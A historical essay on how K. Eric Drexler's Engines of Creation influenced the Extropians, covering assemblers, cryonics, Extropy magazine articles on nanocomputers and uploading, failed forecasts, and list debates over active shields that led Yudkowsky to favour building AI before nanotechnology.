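# How Drexler's Engines of Creation influenced the Extropians and early transhumanism

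## Drexler's book and the people who took it up

The Extropians were a small, early transhumanist movement centred on California. Transhumanists believe that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits, and the limits the Extropians wanted to overcome included death. They published a magazine, *Extropy*, from 1988 to 1996, and ran an email list whose members were arguing about superintelligent machines in the 1990s, well before the subject became a field of its own. Much of their picture of the future matches K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which he proposed machines that would build things by placing atoms one by one. It is harder to say how much of the match is due to the book's influence, because the Extropians also learned from several other people.

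In *California Dreamin'*, the historian W. Patrick McCray describes how Drexler wrote about asteroid mining and solar sails as an MIT student in the 1970s. Drexler then turned to what he called molecular engineering, influenced by a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman and by new work on proteins and microelectronics. He set out the idea in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981, and later presented it to general readers in *Engines*, which had a foreword by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky.

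### Assemblers and replicators

Ordinary manufacturing, from flint axes to silicon chips, handles atoms in bulk. Ribosomes in living cells instead join amino acids one at a time, following instructions in a strand of RNA. Drexler took the ribosome as proof that programmable molecular machines are possible, and asked what engineers could do with similar machines made of tougher material.

Drexler expected biochemists to learn first how to design proteins that fold predictably, which he thought would be easier than predicting how natural proteins fold. They would use those proteins as machine parts, and then use the protein machines to build sturdier ones of ceramic, metal or diamond. Some of these second-generation machines would be assemblers, which engineers could program to bond atoms into almost any stable arrangement, a few at a time. An assembler could make nearly anything its users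 could design, including more assemblers. Drexler estimated that all this would take ten to fifty years. He called it nanotechnology, but that word now covers many materials with very small features, so "molecular nanotechnology" is a clearer name for what he meant.

Drexler again pointed to the cell to answer readers who doubted that such small machines could work amid heat and quantum uncertainty. Some cells copy DNA at ordinary temperatures with fewer than one error in 100 billion operations, because they proofread the copies. This is good evidence for protein machines in water, but weaker evidence for rigid machinery that can build nearly anything. Drexler granted that no cell makes diamond fibre, but replied that evolution cannot shut down a working protein system to replace it. This would explain why nature has no assemblers, but it doesn't show that assemblers would work.

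Drexler estimated how fast a molecular replicator, a machine that can make copies of itself, might reproduce. He put its parts (assembler arms, a reader for the instruction tape, chemical processors, and a simple computer) at under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a margin. A fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules per second. At a similar rate of a million atoms per second, the replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under seventeen minutes, about as long as a bacterium takes under good conditions.

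If only the original did any building, ten hours would yield 36 copies. But every copy builds too, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds, and after *t* seconds there are 2^(*t*/1000) replicators. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which makes 36 doublings:

2^36 = 68,719,476,736

That is about 69 billion machines. A billion carbon atoms weigh roughly 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, so by the same formula their total mass reaches a tonne after some 65 doublings, or 18 hours, and exceeds the Earth's after about 138 doublings, or 38 hours. Drexler gave these times as "less than a day" and "less than two days".

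Drexler added that the bottle of chemicals would run out long before then. The arithmetic therefore shows only that copying speed would not limit a replicator's spread. A shortage of raw material or energy would have to stop it, and a replicator that could feed on living things would have plenty of both. Drexler called the outcome in which runaway replicators consume the living world "gray goo".

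The hopeful half of the book relies on the same growth rate. Drexler argued that a ton of reprogrammed replicators could quickly build a ton of something else, with no labour and with capital that doubles many times a day. He reasoned that even taxes would shrink, since a percentage of a negligible price is negligible. He thought sane people would shun the technology if they could avoid it but not control it. But he also thought military and technological rivalry made it unavoidable, so he proposed controlling it with automated defences he called active shields.

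### Cell repair and the frozen dead

Cryonics is the practice of freezing people soon after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher at a Michigan college, started the movement with a book in 1962, and in January 1967 a group of Californians froze the first person, a retired psychology professor named James Bedford. But when experimenters froze and thawed whole adult mammals, the animals did not revive. Ettinger had suggested that medicine might one day have "fabulous machines" to restore frozen tissue a molecule at a time, but he had no design for them. McCray finds that cryonicists at first largely left unexplained how revival would work, and that nanotechnology gave them a possible answer in the mid-1980s.

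Drexler proposed the cell repair machine, a device about the size of a bacterium or virus that would enter a cell, inspect its molecules and repair them. He argued from parts that nature already has. White blood cells travel through tissue and viruses enter cells. Antibodies recognise molecules by touch, digestive enzymes take them apart, and a dividing cell rebuilds every kind of molecule it contains. Nature lacks a computer to direct the work, but Drexler calculated that a mechanical one a micron wide would fill a thousandth of a typical cell, hold more information than the cell's DNA, and direct many smaller devices.

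DNA repair was Drexler's clearest example. A cell's own enzymes can mend a broken strand but cannot correct a wrong letter, because they have nothing to check it against. A repair machine could compare the same stretch of DNA from three cells and change any letter that differed to match the other two. The method fails only where two copies are wrong at the same place. Drexler estimated that if each copy had one wrong letter per million, the chance of this at any given place would be about one in a trillion. Comparing five copies makes failure far less likely.

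The idea of repair machines mattered to cryonics because it changed the test of success. Doctors who can only help tissue heal itself must keep it functioning. With repair machines, Drexler argued, it would be enough to preserve structure, above all the patterns of cells and proteins in the brain that hold memory and personality. A frozen brain that would never start working again by itself might still be repairable, but if those patterns were lost, nothing could restore them.

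Drexler looked for expert support for his argument that frozen patients could be revived. Gene Brown, who headed the biology department at MIT, agreed that artificial molecular machines could in time separate and repair cross-linked proteins. The neuroanatomist Walle Nauta, also at MIT, agreed that long-term memory shows up as changes in the number and distribution of protein molecules in neurons. Drexler had kept the medical implications out of both conversations to avoid an emotional reaction, which affects how much weight their agreement carries. Their statements support two steps of the argument, but neither man addressed whether freezing an actual patient leaves those proteins in a readable state, as revival requires.

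Cryonicists knew Drexler's argument before *Engines of Creation* was published. In May 1985 the editors of *Cryonics*, the magazine of the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, told readers that molecular engineering was critical to the success of their project. Drexler spoke to life extensionists at Lake Tahoe on 25 May that year, and *Cryonics* (1985) began printing the talk in December. He said people resist being told they might escape death, so he recommended interesting them in nanotechnology for its own sake and letting radical life extension come up as a consequence. Alcor's president, Mike Federowicz, was already using the idea in public by November, when he answered an unfriendly newspaper article by describing the coming molecular technology and devices that would repair cells and reverse freezing injury.

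Not everyone in the movement was convinced. In Alcor's *Cryonics* (1989), Thomas Donaldson mocked the prophets who promise a millennium after the next technical revolution. The editors' list of such revolutions included industrialisation, nuclear power and nanotechnology.

### From the space movement to Foresight

Drexler belonged to the movement for space colonies. Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, had proposed large settlements in free space, and Drexler worked as his research assistant as an undergraduate. In Tucson, two of O'Neill's admirers, Keith Henson and Carolyn Meinel, started the L5 Society, named after a point of gravitational balance where a colony could stay in position. The society never had more than about 5,000 members. McCray places Drexler among its organisers and shows that such people were drawn to it because they rejected the talk of limits that followed the 1972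 report *The Limits to Growth*.

In 1985 Drexler moved to Silicon Valley with his wife, Christine Peterson, a chemical engineer by training and a fellow L5 veteran. The following year they founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto to prepare the public for nanotechnology. They recruited first from the space movement and then from among programmers. Drexler consulted for Xanadu, an early hypertext project, and McCray reports that some of the Xanadu people had also signed up for cryonics. Minsky and the physicist Gerald Feinberg sat on Foresight's board and spoke in favor of cryonics. Anyone who joined one of these groups around 1987 was likely to meet members of the others.

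### The magazine, the institute and the list

Max More came to these ideas through cryonics. According to The Observer (1995), while studying at Oxford he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, and he then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy. There he met Tom W. Bell, who used the pen name Tom Morrow. The two used "extropy" as a metaphor for the opposite of entropy, covering intelligence, order, vitality and the capacity to improve.

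*The Extropian Creed*, an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, dates the first issue of *Extropy* to August/September 1988. In a post on the movement's public image, More (2001) recalled that he and Morrow made 50 photocopies and gave them to anyone who would take them. The magazine ran to 17 issues.

Sources give slightly different dates for the start of the Extropy Institute, the organisation behind the magazine. *The Principles of Extropy*, a retrospective by one of the institute's former directors on the Lifeboat Foundation's site, gives 1990. But Reboil's *Extropy*, an online index to the magazine, lists More's announcement in issue 9 that the institute "launches". Issue 8 reviewed a book from 1991, and the Internet Archive dates issue 10 to 1993, so the announcement must date from between 1991 and 1993. Perhaps the founders set the institute up in 1990 and launched it publicly later.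 More remembered starting it with practically no money.

The email list's founding date is firmer. In *Extropy Institute information*, a sheet he posted to the list as the institute's president, More (1997) wrote that the list was "founded in 1991". The former director's retrospective gives the same year.

Alcor is the most likely route by which Drexler's ideas reached More, since its magazine was promoting them before *Engines* came out. The contents of *Extropy* suggest other routes. Reboil lists two articles by Henson and Arel Lucas, one in issue 2 and one in issue 7 on "selling" cryonics, the problem Drexler had talked about at Lake Tahoe. Fred Chamberlain, a co-founder of Alcor, wrote for issue 5, and issue 10 had an interview with Mark Miller of Xanadu. More, who was still signing as Max T. O'Connor, wrote a column called "Nanotechnology News" for issue 2, so he was following the field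 almost from the start. It is unclear from his recollections or the list of contents when he or Bell first read Drexler's book.

### What else the Extropians read

Several of the movement's central aims were older than *Engines*. Ettinger had proposed cryonics 24 years earlier. In 1976 Timothy Leary, the psychologist and advocate of psychedelic drugs, began promoting a programme of space migration, intelligence increase and life extension, which was close to what the Extropians wanted. The futurist FM-2030, who had named himself after the year he would turn 100, wrote *Are You a Transhuman?*, which *Extropy* reviewed in issue 4. The magazine profiled him in issue 15. Uploading, the copying of a mind from a brain into a computer, had its own advocate in the roboticist Hans Moravec. More reviewed his book *Mind Children* in issue 2.

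Their politics came from elsewhere too. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek held that markets and other useful orders can arise without anyone planning them. More wrote an article called "Order Without Orderers" for issue 7 and another on Hayek's case for competing private currencies for issue 15. More's 1997 sheet presents "spontaneous order" as a way of coping with accelerating change. Readers knew Ayn Rand, the novelist of uncompromising individualism, well enough that a review of two books about her in issue 10 could be titled "Beyond the Poor Man's Extropianism".

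Drexler's early share looks modest by comparison. In issues 2 to 8, only two titles concern nanotechnology or a book by Drexler: More's news column and a review of *Unbounding the Future*, which Drexler wrote with Peterson and Gayle Pergamit. Love, monogamy, anarchy and neural networks take up more room. Titles are a crude measure, since an author who takes cell repair for granted need not mention it in a heading. Unlike Leary and FM-2030, Drexler also had an engineering argument for how their goals might be achieved.

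Discussions on the list would be a better guide than titles, but the public archive starts in 1996, five years after the list did. Even insiders found the early period obscure. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, asked fellow subscribers where he could find an account of who founded the two institutes and how many people they began with. The magazine is better preserved because volunteers collected it. Deku-shrub, a LessWrong user, pieced together most of the 1988–1996 issues after the institute's website had become slow and broken. Those issues are the main evidence of what the Extropians thought of Drexler's ideas before 1996.

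## What nanotechnology promised in Extropy magazine

*Extropy* published little about nanotechnology in its first eight issues but covered it regularly after that. The index at Reboil lists six pieces from issues 9 to 14 by J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, including a review of Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems*. Drexler joined a forum in issue 12 on nanarchy, the Extropians' word for automated police and defence, and gave forecasts for issue 15. The last issue, number 17, had an article on molecular robots and a conference report by Ralph Merkle. Merkle headed a nanotechnology project at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and was designing a molecular robot arm with Drexler.

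Hall and Merkle wrote the most technical of these articles. They largely took Drexler's assemblers for granted and worked out what people could do with them.

### Nanocomputers

Chips in the early 1990s had features about 500 nanometres wide. Hall (1993), in *Nanocomputers*, projected that the existing trend would reduce this to about 10 nanometres in fifteen years, but he reserved the term "nanocomputer" for a machine whose design specifies the position of every atom and whose working parts are single molecules. With switches about a nanometre across, the whole computer could be smaller than a cubic micron.

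Hall used Drexler's rod logic, a mechanical computer design. In the *Wired* article *Nanotech*, Platt (1993) described it as a crisscross of sliding rods, each one molecule thick, with stops that act on the other rods. Drexler estimated that a computer built this way, slightly larger than a virus, could match a personal computer of the day.

Hall's own first attempt was a supercomputer the size of a bacterium. Then he calculated the heat, and found that the machine would release as much for its volume as a low-grade explosive. The trouble comes from a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer identified in 1961. A computer that erases one bit of information must give off at least this much energy:

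*E* = *kT* ln 2 ≈ 2.87 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. A processor with 100,000 gates, each erasing a bit on each of 100 million cycles per second, loses only about 28 nanowatts this way. Real chips gave off at least 100 million times as much for other reasons, so engineers could ignore the limit. But Hall expected nanocomputers to be a trillion times smaller and a thousand times faster. At that speed, the same 100,000 gates packed into a cubic micron would release about 28 microwatts, or 28 megawatts per cubic centimetre.

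Hall's solution was to erase as few bits as possible. When an ordinary computer adds A to B, it calculates the sum, erases the old B and stores the sum in its place. But subtracting A from the sum recovers B, so a suitable circuit could do the addition without erasing anything. If an operation can't be reversed this way, the machine can keep its inputs.

Hall also acknowledged a circularity, since assemblers would need nanocomputers to control them and engineers would need assemblers to build nanocomputers. He compared this with machine tools, which contain parts that other machine tools made. The comparison is fair up to a point, but craftsmen could make the first crude machine tools by hand, and nobody has an equivalent way to make the first assemblers.

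Self-copying raises a similar puzzle, because a machine that builds from instructions seems to need further instructions for making those instructions. Hall gave the mathematician John von Neumann's answer, which living cells also use. One device reads the instructions and builds the machinery, while a separate device copies the instructions without carrying them out.

### Utility fog

In issues 13 and 14, Hall proposed "utility fog", a material made of microscopic robots. *Utility fog*, Hall's conference paper on the same idea, gives the size of these "foglets" as 100 microns, about the width of a human hair. A picture caption on the Foresight Institute's site describes each one as having a body the size of a human cell and twelve arms pointing in all directions. The foglets would link arms in a lattice and could fill the empty air in a room. By changing how they held one another, they could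 imitate most everyday materials. For example, a patch of fog might stiffen into a chair and loosen again when the sitter got up.

Hall assumed computers that could run a billion instructions per second in each cubic micron, and electric motors that delivered a milliwatt from the same volume. For the motors, that is a gigawatt per cubic centimetre, about the output of a large power station. If each robot, or foglet, takes up a cube 100 microns wide, a cubic metre holds a trillion of them. Hall's plan therefore depended on Drexler's ideas both for molecular machinery with this performance and for self-copying assemblers that could make so many robots at an affordable price.

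### Merkle's uploading estimate

In "Uploading Consciousness", from issue 11, Merkle asked how big a computer a human mind would need. He argued that a computer can model a brain because the brain is a material object, physics describes how material objects behave, and computers can model physics. The known ways of examining a brain in enough detail would destroy it, so he suggested waiting until its owner was legally dead. *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) reprinted the article.

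Merkle began with the most wasteful description, a list of every atom. The brain is about 0.1 metres across, and a useful record must place each atom to within 0.01 nanometres, or one part in 10 billion. That takes 33 bits for each of three coordinates, plus a few for the type of atom, or about 100 bits per atom. A brain has over 10^26 atoms. Merkle then cut the total by describing larger pieces. A whole protein needs only about 150 bits, since its type determines where its thousands of atoms go. The position of each mitochondrion, the part of a cell that supplies energy, hardly matters to thought.

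| What the computer records | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| Every atom | 10^28 |
| Every synapse, at 100 bits each | 10^17 |
| Only what a person remembers | 10^9 |

The last figure comes from Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research. He analysed experiments on memory for text, pictures, music and nonsense syllables, and found that people retained about two bits per second whatever the material. Merkle settled on 10^18 bits to be safe.

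Merkle estimated the brain's computing speed in three ways. First, he multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 10^16 operations per second. Second, he started from the retina, which does about 10^10 additions per second. The brain has 100 to 10,000 times as many nerve cells, which suggests 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. Third, he divided the power the brain spends on useful computation, perhaps 10 watts, by the energy a nerve impulse uses to travel a millimetre, roughly the distance between synapses. That energy is about 3.2 × 10^-12 joules, which gives about 3 × 10^12 operations per second. He thought the true figure lay towards the low end but used the highest estimate, 10^16.

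He concluded that a computer of this capacity should fit in a cubic centimetre in the early twenty-first century. By his figures, a cubic centimetre of brain has about 10^23 atoms, so a computer of similar density could use 100,000 atoms for each bit, compared with about 16 in DNA. A cubic centimetre is therefore ample space if engineers can build with molecules, but far too small if they can't.

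Merkle admitted that the model would drift away from the original brain, but argued that a beer or a night's sleep also changes how a brain behaves. If neither outside testers nor the upload noticed a difference, he thought there was little reason to object. This is a reasonable test of whether the copy resembles the person, but less convincing as proof that the person survives, because two copies running side by side would both pass.

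Merkle cited Moravec rather than Drexler in the article, but like Drexler he expected molecular hardware and saw cryonics as a stopgap. He advised readers who might die before the technology arrived that they could have themselves frozen and wait for it.

### Means and ends

More published the first *Extropian Principles*, a statement of the movement's values, in issue 6 and revised it several times. Version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) lists seven principles: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. Nanotechnology appears only in the explanations of these principles. Under practical optimism, More counts it among the fields that had more researchers than ever before. Under intelligent technology, he writes that biotechnology, nanotechnology and expansion into space can remove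 limits on resources. He also puts molecular nanotechnology last in a list of fifteen developments that would speed up change, a list that also includes genetic engineering, artificial intelligence and computer networks.

More wrote that the principles deliberately avoided committing anyone to particular technologies, and that technology was a means of improving life, not an end in itself. An Extropian could decide that Drexler was wrong about assemblers and still want a longer life and a better mind, but would have less reason to expect them soon. Several of the movement's boldest plans, above all cryonics, needed a technology that could repair or rebuild things at the molecular scale, and Drexler had offered the most detailed candidate.

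### A vision or a faith

Thomas Donaldson, who had mocked technological prophets in *Cryonics*, complained about them again in a letter to an email list for cryonicists. He wrote that people who said "when nanotechnology comes" reminded him of nineteenth-century Christians awaiting the Millennium. He had once told a believer in nanotechnology that doctors were already testing modified white blood cells against cancer. The believer shrugged and said that nanotechnology would do much more.

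Hall (1992), in *Nanotechnology and Faith*, thought the complaint deserved an answer. He defined a vision as a picture of a wonderful future that someone has reasonable grounds to believe in. A faith, in his sense, is a belief that people hold without reasonable evidence. He then named three ideas that can turn a vision into a faith:

- **Panacea** is the belief that once the hoped-for thing arrives, nothing will be wrong any more. Hall's counterexample was the car, which had left people better off without making life idyllic. He expected nanotechnology to bring worse legal tangles, and accidents, terrorism and war on a larger scale.
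- **Incomparability** is the belief that one's own vision is so superior that alternatives need no serious thought. Hall pointed out that biomolecular engineering or ordinary chemistry might achieve many of the same effects, and that programmers might reach artificial intelligence through clever software without simulating brains.
- **Apostasy** is the belief that doubters are sinners and that believers have a duty to convert them.

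Hall found no Apostasy among nanotechnology's supporters, since nobody called it a sin to doubt "the Word of Saint Eric", but he did see some Panacea and Incomparability.

*Extropy* does fairly well on his tests. Its editors hardly treated nanotechnology as the only way forward, since they also printed a long series on neural networks, articles on genetic algorithms and DNA computers, and plain advice about exercise, diet and melatonin. They gave space to critics too. The charge that the magazine treated nanotechnology as a panacea is harder to dismiss. Contributors to the nanarchy forum took the dangers seriously, but Merkle told readers, half joking, that if they could bridge the few decades before uploading, "then you've got it made". More's claim that new technology can remove limits on resources also comes close to treating technology as a panacea.

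Hall's definition requires reasonable grounds, but his three signs do not cover how to judge them. In 1992 the grounds for assemblers were calculations, simulations and the example of living cells, and sceptics disputed whether those were enough.

### Talking and building

Charles Platt, a science writer, was a friendly sceptic. More had reviewed his novel *The Silicon Man* in issue 8, and issue 13 printed Platt's "Two Questions for Extropians" with a response from More. The year before issue 13, Platt had surveyed laboratories for *Wired* to find out whether anyone was building what Drexler described.

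There were few results so far. Merkle and Drexler had designed a robot arm of about four million atoms, but it existed only in simulation. The smallest real control devices were 1,000 times too big to handle single atoms in three dimensions. At IBM, Don Eigler had used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which has an extremely fine probe, to push xenon atoms around a surface and spell the company's initials. Merkle compared building with such tools to making a wristwatch "with a sharpened stick". He still thought real results might come in about twenty years.

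Edward Wolf, who had run a nanofabrication centre at Cornell with a budget of $4 million a year, told Platt that nobody knew how to do three-dimensional assembly and that nanotechnology had been "oversold". He was right that the method was missing, but he also said he hadn't thought Drexler's work important enough to read, so his criticism is weak evidence about Drexler's calculations. Drexler answered that most researchers care about what their own team can test this year with the money available, and seldom ask what many teams could develop over a decade or two.

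Nick Szabo, another regular contributor to *Extropy*, gave a different answer in *Theoretical Applied Science* (1994). He wrote that people often asked why those in nanotechnology only talked about it, and replied that building was not yet their job. Computer theorists study which problems any computer could solve, and leave the programming to others. Nanotechnologists could likewise use well-established physics to find out which machines are possible. He thought assemblers, unlike wormholes or good long-range weather forecasts, needed no new scientific discovery, but he called hopes for them in the near term "false optimism".

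Szabo thought this work was useful in practice even if nobody built anything for decades. Someone deciding whether to sign up for cryonics needs to know what medicine could possibly do after 200 years, and governments that plan fifty years ahead should know which technologies might exist by then. He also wanted people to draw up speculative business plans, because another Extropian, Tim May, had raised the problem of a "product desert", with few things to sell between existing industry and assemblers.

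Szabo's defence is the best answer to Platt's doubts, but he concedes a lot in making it. A design can obey every known law of physics even if nobody has a way to make it, and he gives no date for when anyone might.

### The forecasts of 1995

For issue 15, seven people gave dates: Drexler, More, Szabo, FM-2030, Mark Miller, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, and Stephen Bridge of Alcor. According to Tabarrok's *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (2023), they estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when machines that consume asteroids and reproduce would exist. Drexler reportedly expected complete assemblers, revived cryonics patients, uploaded minds and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system by 2026. None of these has happened, and a later comparison of the seven placed him last.

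Drexler had made a similar mistake two years earlier. A database of predictions at Elon University records his 1993 forecast that devices would reach molecular size around 2015, so that a million supercomputers of the day could fit in a pocket. In 2015 the world's fastest supercomputer filled a large hall and was still slower than a million of the fastest 1993 machines. Merkle's twenty years ended in 2013. His computing target for uploading has fared better. Supercomputers passed 10^16 operations per second in 2011, but they are still far larger than a cubic centimetre, and nobody has scanned a whole human brain down to its synapses.

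The ten-to-fifty-year range in *Engines* runs until 2036. Some of the steps Drexler predicted there have also happened. He expected biochemists to start by designing proteins that fold predictably, and they now do this routinely; David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for such work. Physicists can place single atoms on a surface with scanning probes, as Eigler did, and have built experimental electronic devices that way, but scanning-probe methods are slow and work on only a few kinds of material. As of December 2026, nobody has used designed proteins to build the harder second generation of machines that Drexler described, or built an assembler.

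## Whether nanotechnology could be survived, and the case for building AI first

The Extropians who expected assemblers within a few decades also had to ask whether anyone would survive them. An accident might release gray goo, and an army could design replicators to kill. Drexler proposed an active shield that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. Arguments over whether such a shield could work led Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young subscriber to the Extropians list, to conclude that people should build a superintelligent AI before anyone built an assembler.

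### Drexler's shield

Drexler modelled the active shield on white blood cells. He contrasted it with a fixed wall, which he thought an organised enemy would eventually get through. To develop a shield, engineers would pit attacking and defending machines against each other in sealed laboratories. Each laboratory would have a working space no wider than a human hair, and a charge that would burn the contents if anyone broke in. Engineers would then test the best designs in Earthlike surroundings in space.

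Drexler expected dangerous replicators to become possible before anything that could stop them, because they would be far simpler, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. To gain time, he suggested giving the public only limited assemblers, which would make a fixed range of products and resist reprogramming. The builders could also destroy the records of how they had made the first assemblers. He admitted that these tactics would only delay others.

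Drexler wanted the democracies to be the "leading force", his term for the group that developed assemblers first. He argued that if they banned the research at home, a more repressive state would take the lead. He doubted that a worldwide ban would work, because biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps with no obvious place to stop, and inspectors could hardly find microscopic weapons in a secret laboratory. He also distrusted a balance of power, since a country that fell a single day behind might be lost. Writing during the Cold War, he wanted the democracies to keep a comfortable lead, proceed cautiously and avoid threatening the Soviet government's control of its own territory.

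He based part of his case for the shield on biology. Cells and bodies have fought molecular replicators for a billion years, helped by home ground and stockpiled resources. He granted that these defences often fail. Failure matters more for a shield than for an immune system, because a species can recover after disease kills many of its members, but the Earth has only one biosphere.

His better argument was about resources. He expected the leading force to stop rivals from catching up, so its shields would face only what an attacker could gather in secret. If it also had automated engineers that worked a million times faster than people, it could do a million years' worth of design in one year. But Drexler did not claim that a shield would beat an equal opponent, and he thought the outcome of an open arms race would be hard to predict. His most confident case for defence therefore assumed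 that one group would have overwhelming power and very capable AI. Subscribers were still arguing in 2001 about how much AI he had meant. One replied that a nanocomputer need not be an AI, that an AI need not be a superintelligence, and that "smart enough is possibly much safer than too smart".

### Police without a government

Overwhelming government power was an awkward thing to propose to readers of *Extropy*, which had printed an article called "Our Enemy, 'The State'" in issue 5. Drexler shared some of their fear of the state. He warned that a state with assemblers could surround people with tiny surveillance devices or drug whole populations, and might not need its people once machines did the work. He wrote that only totalitarian policing could permanently prevent independent development, and that if anything like a modern government did the policing, it would be "a cure roughly as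 dangerous as the disease".

Keith Henson, co-founder of the L5 Society, doubted that governments were even competent to do it. In *They Haven't Got a Clue* (1992), he compared dealing with them to dealing with a "brain-damaged elephant". His example was a 1988 raid in which the coroner of Riverside County, California, seized Alcor's computers while searching for Dora Kent, whom Alcor had frozen. One computer held members' email, for which the coroner had no warrant. The county kept the machines for about eleven months and later paid $30,000 to settle the members' lawsuit.

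The story shows that local officials did not understand a two-year-old law on electronic privacy. It is weaker evidence about nanotechnology, because Henson exempted the military from his complaint, and Drexler noted that the military was already funding research in molecular technology.

Some Extropians considered replacing government with automated policing, which they called "nanarchy". The Nanotechnology Now glossary, reproduced in askhoma's *Naneologisms* (2008), credits the word to Mark Miller and specifies that the policing works "without any human control". (The same glossary defines a "nanarchist" differently, as a person who gets round government control in order to use nanotechnology.) *Extropy* held its forum on the idea in issue 12, which Reboil's *Robin Hanson* dates to 1994. Reboil lists the contributors as the economist Robin Hanson, Hal Finney, Szabo, Drexler and Dinkelacker.

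In a state, officials decide how to enforce the law, and legislators can change it. Under nanarchy, machines would enforce the rules and nobody could order them to make an exception. Private defence, which many libertarians preferred to a state, lets people hire firms to protect them and dismiss those they dislike. Active shields could fit that model too. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, told the list in 1997 that in a world with nanotechnology he would invest in several shields and make them slightly different from everybody else's. An attack that got past one design might then fail against the next.

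Drexler had described something close to nanarchy in *Engines*, although his example was a defence against nuclear missiles. Satellites would fire only at a massive flight of missiles, whichever side had launched it, and no general would command them from day to day. A libertarian could like such a system because it would have no ruler to corrupt. But people would still have to write its rules, and whoever installed it worldwide would, at that moment, need the power that libertarians feared. The rules might also contain mistakes, and if the builders kept a way to correct them, the machines would still be under human control.

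### Spears and shields

On 20 August 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked the list whether anyone knew of work on the feasibility of active shields against an enemy with nanotechnology. Drexler had told him that a stable world containing both nanotechnology and intelligent life was possible. Bostrom tended to agree, but he worried that to get there civilisation might have to "tunnel" through a region in which it could not survive, as a particle in quantum physics can pass a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. Drexler's own account includes such a region, the period when dangerous replicators are possible but shields are not ready.

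Posters discussed the general problem in a thread called "spears versus shields" from 27 February to 2 March 1998. Sandberg argued that nanodefences would work against nanoweapons but not against large weapons such as nuclear bombs. A bomb hidden in a van could kill people much farther away than anyone could detect it. The programmer Wei Dai suggested armour made of cooperating nanomachines, which would shield the wearer from heat and blast and repair radiation damage. Nanotechnology might also make sensors so cheap that a city could put a nuclear detector on every street corner.

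Sandberg replied that armour would help only a little, since a building might still fall on the wearer. He added that a bomber could wrap the weapon in lead to hide it from the detectors. He thought it better to be somewhere else, or to have a backup. Michael Lorrey expected companies to sell defences once terrorists had shown they could bring a bomb into a city. He was thinking of technology from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme. Sandberg asked how that would stop a terrorist who parked the van and left by commuter train. Lorrey then proposed a network of radiation sensors, with each community running its own defences.

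Others proposed protecting people by backing up their brains. Bobby Martin suggested that nanomachines could continuously record a person's brain and store copies elsewhere. Philip Witham added that murder would lose much of its point if everyone had hidden backups. Witham agreed with Sandberg that defence had never held out forever, but observed that people had already survived for some time with the power to destroy themselves.

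Yudkowsky was much less hopeful. He called active shields "a pipe dream" on 5 January 1999, in a thread titled "Major Technologies". He conceded that they might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but wrote that "military red goo", meaning replicators designed as weapons, "will win every single time". He thought nanotechnology would be more destructive than nuclear bombs, easier to develop unnoticed and better suited to a first strike, so the threat of retaliation would not keep the peace. He also thought nuclear powers might attack early for fear of what a rival was building.

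He took much of this from Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper in the Foresight Institute's archive. Gubrud argued that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, but self-replicating weapons production would make a confrontation between roughly equal powers unstable and pressure each side to strike first.

Yudkowsky's favourite objection to the shield was that nobody had designed one to withstand a nuclear weapon. One subscriber thought this unfair, like expecting an elevator's security system to work when someone blows up the building, and said defenders should list the threats and find a countermeasure for each. That is sensible design advice, but it does not protect the people behind the shield if the enemy has both nuclear weapons and nanotechnology, as Yudkowsky expected. In "Nanotech Arms Race", an offshoot of the same discussion, he argued that an attacker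 could use nanotechnology to make fusion bombs and fire them at the shield.

His most persistent opponent there was Billy Brown, who agreed that nanotechnology could be hugely destructive but disputed the engineering. Brown thought someone might use it to make a one-kilogram nuclear weapon, but not a one-milligram one, because nanotechnology rearranges atoms and cannot change how their nuclei behave. He also expected cheap robots of many sizes to beat swarms of microscopic ones. Yudkowsky answered that nanobots could link arms to form a robot of any size, then turn to dust when anyone came looking. This resembles Hall's utility fog. Brown replied that linked nanobots could copy the rough mechanics of a larger robot but not its specialised equipment.

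The best argument that attackers have the advantage applies whichever of these devices are used. An attacker chooses the time, place and weapon, and may prepare in secret. The defender has to anticipate every method and may be defeated by a single failure. But an attacker needs material and energy, and gathering them can reveal the attack. Brown wrote in March 2000 that a thin cloud of nanobots might arrive unseen, but that defenders could spot a dense swarm and destroy most of it with ordinary large weapons. He thought a sealed habitat with a good artificial immune system could deal with the few that got in.

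The two sides disagreed partly because they wanted to save different things. Sandberg's van would defeat most plans to protect a particular city, but it would not threaten humanity if people were widely scattered. Even Brown thought a determined attacker would eventually land a big bomb on the Earth, so he recommended moving into space or very deep underground, which would not help people who had not yet moved.

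### Yudkowsky's recollection

In his 2008 essay *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky described growing up believing that people who worried about technology were usually wrong. He thought the "first crack" in this belief came in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about whether attack with molecular nanotechnology would be easier than defence. Some people talked about unassailable walls of diamond-like material. He pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, and that people could not even secure computer networks, where they can observe and control every bit. By the end of the debate, he had noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life from Earth was at risk.

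He already wanted to build AI as fast as possible. After the debate he still did, "but now, with a different reason": AI had to come before nanotechnology. He told the story as a criticism of himself, because he had learned something alarming and found that it supported the plan he already had.

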